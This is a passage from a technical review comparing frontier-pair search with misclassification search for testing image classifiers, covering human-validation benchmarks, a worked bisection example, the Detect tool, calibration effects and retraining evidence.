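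The search therefore moves towards the boundary and crosses it, but it returns only the image with the clearest wrong label in the last batch and discards the correctly labelled images from just before the crossing. A tester who kept the code of one of those images could bisect between it and the code of the misclassified image. This would take about ten more queries and usually give a frontier pair.

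The benchmark covered five tasks, with 100 starting codes and up to 250 rounds for each type of generator. Two of the 364 assessors judged each image whose label had changed. The table gives the results for the larger of the two mutation sizes. A failure counts as confirmed if assessors found the image valid and still saw its source class.

| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion model |
|---|---|---|---|
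| MNIST | 36 of 99 confirmed | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| SVHN | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet, teddy bear | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet, pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

Overall, people confirmed 363 of 1,104 label changes, or about a third. Diffusion models did best on the more complex images, though by less than the paper's text claims. The text reports up to 32 times as many preserved labels as GANs on CIFAR-10, but the counts are 37 and 5, and 32 seems to be the difference between them.

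### One path and two classifiers

Suppose a generator produces a path of images from a 5 at t = 0 to a 6 at t = 1, and people switch from calling them 5 to calling them 6 at t = 0.5. Classifier A switches too early, at 0.3. Classifier B switches at 0.5, but it also labels the images between 0.10 and 0.14 as 8, with a probability of up to 0.99.

Bisection gives the following results, if B's label at exactly 0.5 counts as 6.

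| Step | A: midpoint and label | A: remaining interval | B: midpoint and label | B: remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5000, 6 | 0 to 0.5000 | 0.5000, 6 | 0 to 0.5000 |
| 2 | 0.2500, 5 | 0.2500 to 0.5000 | 0.2500, 5 | 0.2500 to 0.5000 |
| 3 | 0.3750, 6 | 0.2500 to 0.3750 | 0.3750, 5 | 0.3750 to 0.5000 |
| 4 | 0.3125, 6 | 0.2500 to 0.3125 | 0.4375, 5 | 0.4375 to 0.5000 |
| 5 | 0.2813, 5 | 0.2813 to 0.3125 | 0.4688, 5 | 0.4688 to 0.5000 |
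| 6 | 0.2969, 5 | 0.2969 to 0.3125 | 0.4844, 5 | 0.4844 to 0.5000 |

For A, people see a 5 at both ends of the final interval, so the classifier's boundary is in the wrong place. For B, the search converges on the point where people also change their answer, so that boundary is well placed. But the second step discards everything below 0.25, so later steps can't reach the misclassified region around 0.12.

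The simplest misclassification search, which tries random positions on the path, can find both problems. With 20 positions, it has a 99% chance of hitting A's errors, which cover a fifth of the path, and a 56% chance of hitting B's pocket. A 95% chance of hitting B's pocket takes 74 positions.

A wrong label at 0.42 does not locate A's boundary, because the errors could begin at 0.41, 0.3 or 0.05. To find the boundary, the tester would have to bisect between 0 and 0.42. Bisection also works for B after a wrong label at 0.12. Bisecting towards 0 finds one edge of the pocket at 0.10, and bisecting towards the correct label at 0.25 finds the other at 0.14.

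The misclassification search also gives people more images to check. It treats every image on the path as a 5, so when a classifier correctly labels an image beyond 0.5 as a 6, the search counts a failure. Only 29% of A's apparent failures and 7% of B's are real. After bisection, people need to check only two images.

### The change that altered the label

The most common argument for frontier pairs is that they isolate the change that caused the failure. Riccio and Tonella add that pairing keeps failures close to valid inputs, whereas a search for single failures can produce inputs that the system doesn't need to handle. Their claim that pairs "ensure" this closeness is too strong, because a correctly handled input may itself be invalid. Nearly all the frontier roads for their good driving system were invalid. Their comparison with DLFuzz doesn't isolate the effect of pairing, since DLFuzz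 also alters images in a different way.

A frontier pair shows where the label changed but gives less information about why. Suppose an image of a 5 starts with a margin of 0.9, and three changes, to its slant, its stroke width and its lower curve, each reduce the margin by 0.35. After two changes the margin is 0.2, and after the third it is −0.15. The frontier pair will differ only in whichever change came last, although all three contributed equally.

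The generator may also change more than one thing at a time. When Weissl and colleagues used HyNeA to reverse one judgement about a face, such as whether it was smiling, on average 11% of the classifier's other judgements also flipped. Some of the new judgements may have been correct, but the two images clearly differed in more than the chosen attribute.

Chen, Weissl and Stocco (2026), in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models*, try to name the responsible feature directly. Their tool, Detect, works on StyleGAN's style channels, the individual numbers that control single feature maps in each layer. Their generator has 9,088 of them. Channels separate visual features better than the intermediate latent code does, with a disentanglement score of 0.75 compared with 0.54. Detect takes five steps:

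1. Generate an image and use gradients to estimate how strongly each channel affects the classifier's raw score.
2. Keep the most sensitive channels, up to 15 in each coarse or middle layer and five in each fine layer.
3. Shift one channel at a time in the direction that lowers the classifier's confidence, and keep those that lower the score by more than 40%.
4. Ask a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, whether the visible change concerns the attribute being classified.
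5. For relevant changes, find the smallest shift that alters the label, and ask the vision-language model for the new correct label.

For a glasses classifier, for example, a channel that adds or removes glasses is relevant, but one that mainly changes the eyebrows is not. If shifting the eyebrow channel causes a large drop in the score, that exposes a weakness even if the label stays the same. Detect starts every shift from the same original image, so it avoids crediting whichever change came last, but it can't find failures that require two changes together.

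Chen and colleagues applied Detect to two classifiers that recognise glasses and found differences that their accuracies, 99.70% and 99.17%, do not show. Relevant channels made up 65% of the influential ones for the first classifier, a fully retrained ResNet-50, and 41% for the second, a vision transformer whose main network stayed frozen. Among irrelevant features, the transformer reacted more to lighting and face width, and the ResNet more to eyebrow height, clothing and frame style.

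The classification of channels is less clear-cut than it appears from these percentages. For the transformer, the published counts are 39 relevant and 56 irrelevant channels, but only 60 different channels were selected. At least 35 must appear in both groups, which seems inconsistent with a majority vote that gives each channel one label. One could also reasonably argue that the style of the frames is relevant to detecting glasses.

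Detect gets closer to the boundary than Mimicry on some tasks but not others, although Chen and colleagues claim in the abstract that it outperforms Mimicry. On glasses, Detect's average distance is 0.04, compared with 3.00 for Mimicry. On gender, the full version of Detect is further away than Mimicry (2.44 compared with 1.87), but a simplified version that tries every sensitive channel is closer (0.57). Mimicry gets closer on cars, and there is no clear difference on dog breeds. Two lists of probabilities can't be 3.00 apart, so the figures for faces probably use raw scores and shouldn't be compared with the others.

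### Which classes adjoin

Frontier searches can also show which classes border each other. The best evidence for this comes from Kang and colleagues' SINVAD experiments on confusable digits and mixed training labels.

A tester can count the wrong labels from a misclassification search to find which classes border the source class, if the search stops soon after leaving the source region. A search that goes further may pass through a neighbouring class and end in a more distant one. In the ImageNet tests by Weissl and colleagues, at least three quarters of GIFTbench's new labels were outside the starting image's two most probable classes. A count of such labels would be a poor guide to the nearest borders, although the starting image's second-ranked class is also only a rough guide to them.

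Weißl and colleagues point out that reaching many different labels isn't always desirable. They suggest that a 7 has meaningful borders with 1 and 5 but probably not with 8, so a tool that turns 7s into every other digit may have poor control over its images. This is plausible, but they don't measure which digits share borders. A classifier may well have a border between 7 and 8 among all possible pixel patterns, so a map of neighbouring classes depends on the generator as well as the classifier, as SINVAD's escape rates do.

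Failures can also reveal regions where a classifier is weak, without any search for borders. Speth, Jasper and colleagues (2025), in *Generating Latent Space-Aware Test Cases for Neural Networks using Gradient-Based Search*, searched for misclassifications in the latent space of a VAE and grouped them by latent code. They found failures for every class of MNIST and of GTSRB, a dataset of German traffic signs, and did up to 75 times better than random sampling. They also checked that the method detected faults they had planted in a network. The groups show roughly where a classifier has trouble but not where that trouble begins, which frontier pairs show.

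### The frontier as a measure of quality

The idea that a good classifier fails only where images stop being valid rests mainly on DeepJanus's comparison of two models of very different quality. But the generator also affects how readable the failures are, as the benchmark by Maryam and colleagues clearly shows.

DeepJanus's logic implies that a classifier is worse if people can still recognise more of the images it gets wrong. When a GAN generated the images, people confirmed 44% of the MNIST classifier's failures and 7% of the CIFAR-10 classifier's, so the MNIST classifier would look worse. With a diffusion model, they confirmed 14% and 43%, which reverses the order. The classifiers' accuracies were 99.46% and 86.38% with both generators. This isn't a direct test of DeepJanus, because the failures come from a misclassification search and the tasks differ. It still shows that the share of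 recognisable failures means little unless we know which generator produced the images.

Using one generator with fixed settings, and comparing only classifiers for the same task, avoids most of this problem. Detect's results for the two glasses classifiers come closest to the untested case of equal accuracy, but they concern which features influence a classifier, not where its boundary lies.

### Near ties and retraining

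A near tie can also indicate that the next round of training may change the classifier's label for an image. *Feedback Learning for Improving the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2019) derives, for a classifier with one layer and two classes, that training on an image just past the boundary with its original label moves its score back towards the correct side.

The size of the movement shows why near ties are the easiest labels to flip. Let the score be

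f(x) = w · x + b

where x is the list of pixel values, w holds the weights, b is a constant, and the classifier answers 5 if f is negative and 6 if it is positive. With the usual cross-entropy loss, one training step on an image that should be a 5 changes its score by

−α × (‖x‖² + 1) × p(6)

where α is the learning rate. Suppose α × (‖x‖² + 1) is 0.5. An image with a score of 0.2 has p(6) = 0.55, and a single step takes its score to −0.075, which corrects the label. An image with a score of 4.6 has p(6) = 0.99 and needs 11 steps.

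By the same calculation, a correct label with a score of −0.2 can easily become wrong when the developer trains the classifier on other data. A misclassification search never reports such an image because its label is still right, but a frontier search does, so the developer can recheck it after each update. This advantage is theoretical, because nobody in these studies retrained a classifier and counted whether labels flipped more often among near ties than among other images.

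Several researchers have instead retrained on generated images to improve the classifier. Chen and colleagues retrained the last layer of the ResNet on a mixture of 80% original training images and 20% images from Detect. Accuracy on held-out Detect images rose from 93.5% to 100%, and accuracy on the ordinary test set stayed at 99.7%. The retrained classifier therefore learned to handle Detect's images, but this is weaker evidence of a general improvement, because a vision-language model labeled both the training and the held-out images. A random split can also put one version of a face in the training set and another in the held-out set.

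In *Enhancing the Robustness of Deep Neural Networks by Boundary Conditional GAN* (2019), a GAN learns to generate images near the classifier's boundary. The classifier then trains on these images, each labeled with the class the GAN was asked to generate, along with clean images that keep its ordinary accuracy from falling. The method is meant to make the classifier more resistant to adversarial attacks, so success wouldn't necessarily mean better performance on new kinds of images. The labels are also a concern, because an image between a 5 and a 6 may not belong to the requested class.

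Showing that boundary inputs are better training material than ordinary failures would require training one copy of a classifier on boundary inputs and another on the same number of ordinary failures. No such experiment has turned up. Detect's experiment has no group trained on ordinary failures, and the retraining with ARGUS images compared blends only with ordinary test images. *Learning-Based Testing for Deep Learning* (2025) compares ways of choosing adversarial inputs for retraining, which is a different question. Its summary describes its method's gains as consistently higher, but accuracy fell in some of the detailed results.

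### Confident errors and failures in use

B's pocket of errors illustrates the main weakness of frontier search. The pocket has a boundary, since the label changes at 0.10 and again at 0.14, but the search misses it by converging on a different boundary. Weißl and colleagues similarly distinguish borders with other classes from internal boundaries around adversarial regions inside a class. Mimicry searches for the borders with other classes.

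A search that rewards variety, as DeepJanus does, has a better chance of finding such pockets. Checking points along the path first also helps, but only if they are close enough together. Points 0.05 apart can miss a pocket 0.04 wide. The classifier's probabilities may not reveal the pocket either, if B still assigns 98% probability to 5 just before the pocket begins.

Many searches, including Mimicry and the one by Maryam and colleagues, also reject starting images that the classifier mislabels. In the benchmark, this removed 392 of the 1,500 starting images. The human study covered only images that the search had altered, so it did not include these 392. Some were surely bad images, especially those from the ImageNet VAE, but others may have been the plain, confident errors that a tester most wants to see.

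Neither kind of search measures how often a classifier will fail in use. Suppose half of the images it receives are spread evenly between 0 and 0.2 on the example path, and the other half between 0.8 and 1. Classifier A's badly placed boundary then causes no mistakes, while classifier B mislabels 10% of the images even though bisection found no problem with it. To estimate a failure rate, a developer needs a random sample of images from actual use, labeled by people.

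### Faults and ambiguous images

A frontier search also produces many images that are hard for people. On the example path, classifier B's near tie at 0.5 is reasonable because people hesitate there too, while classifier A's near tie at 0.3 is a weakness.

Distinguishing the two cases requires several assessors per image, because people can disagree about an image even when each of them feels sure. In the HyNeA study, assessors answered "unsure" about only 2.5% of the images from HyNeA and 7.5% of those from each of the other tools, but they often contradicted one another. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.34, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

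Misclassification search has a similar problem, since a wrong label on an ambiguous image isn't a clear fault. The problem is worse for a search that targets near ties, because a good classifier's near ties should often be ambiguous images.

### What equal probabilities measure

Two nearly equal softmax probabilities mean only that the raw scores for those two classes are close. The image may still be far from the boundary in pixels or in latent space, because the distance to a change of label also depends on how quickly the scores change with the image. Conversely, an image in B's pocket can have a probability of 0.99 for the wrong class and be only 0.02 of the path's length from an image that is classified correctly.

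Suppose A's raw score for 5 minus its raw score for 6 is 10 × (0.3 − t), and the other classes are negligible. Rescaling the raw scores gives two modified copies of A, one with this difference multiplied by 5 and the other with it divided by 5.

| Version of A | p(5) at t = 0 | p(5) at t = 0.25 | p(5) at t = 0.3 | Positions with a gap below 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.95 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.280 to 0.320 |
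| Difference × 5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.296 to 0.304 |
| Difference ÷ 5 | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.200 to 0.400 |

All three versions assign the same label to any given image, and their boundary is at 0.3. But if we define a boundary input as an image whose top two probabilities differ by less than 0.1, boundary inputs cover 25 times as much of the path in the last version as in the second.

Calibration measures how accurate each version's probabilities are. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the labels to which it gives a probability of 0.8 are right. Developers often improve calibration by rescaling the scores in this way, which changes which images count as near ties without moving the boundary. A classifier that is well calibrated on ordinary images may still be poorly calibrated on images that a search has selected for being unusual.

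This matters little when two tools test the same classifier, because both work from the same probabilities, but it matters much more when a tester compares classifiers. A classifier that seems to have many boundary inputs may only have flatter scores, so the tester should also report how far the image or its latent code has to move before the label changes.

### Comparing the two goals directly

The fairest comparison of frontier search and misclassification search would use the same generator, starting codes and number of queries for both. No such published experiment was found, though one may exist. The closest available evidence comes from two separate studies of Mimicry on ImageNet.

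Weißl and colleagues used Mimicry to search for near ties. Weissl and colleagues later gave it HyNeA's goal, with at most about 2,700 queries per image instead of 15,000. People recognised the source class in 19% of ratings with the first goal and 29% with the second. The lower rate for near ties makes sense, since nothing in that search favours preserving the source class. But the two studies also used different sets of classes and different questions for raters, so the gap can't be attributed to the goal.

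The escape ratios, 7% for near ties and 52% for wrong labels on a similar WideResNet-50 classifier, are hard to compare because the two studies appear to define them differently. The earlier study counted images whose two leading classes no longer included the source class. The formula in the later study counts new labels that were not among the starting image's two leading classes, although the text describes it as identical to the original.

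A tester could do a controlled experiment with the existing tool by running both versions of Mimicry on the same pairs of codes and asking people to judge the results without knowing which goal was used for each.
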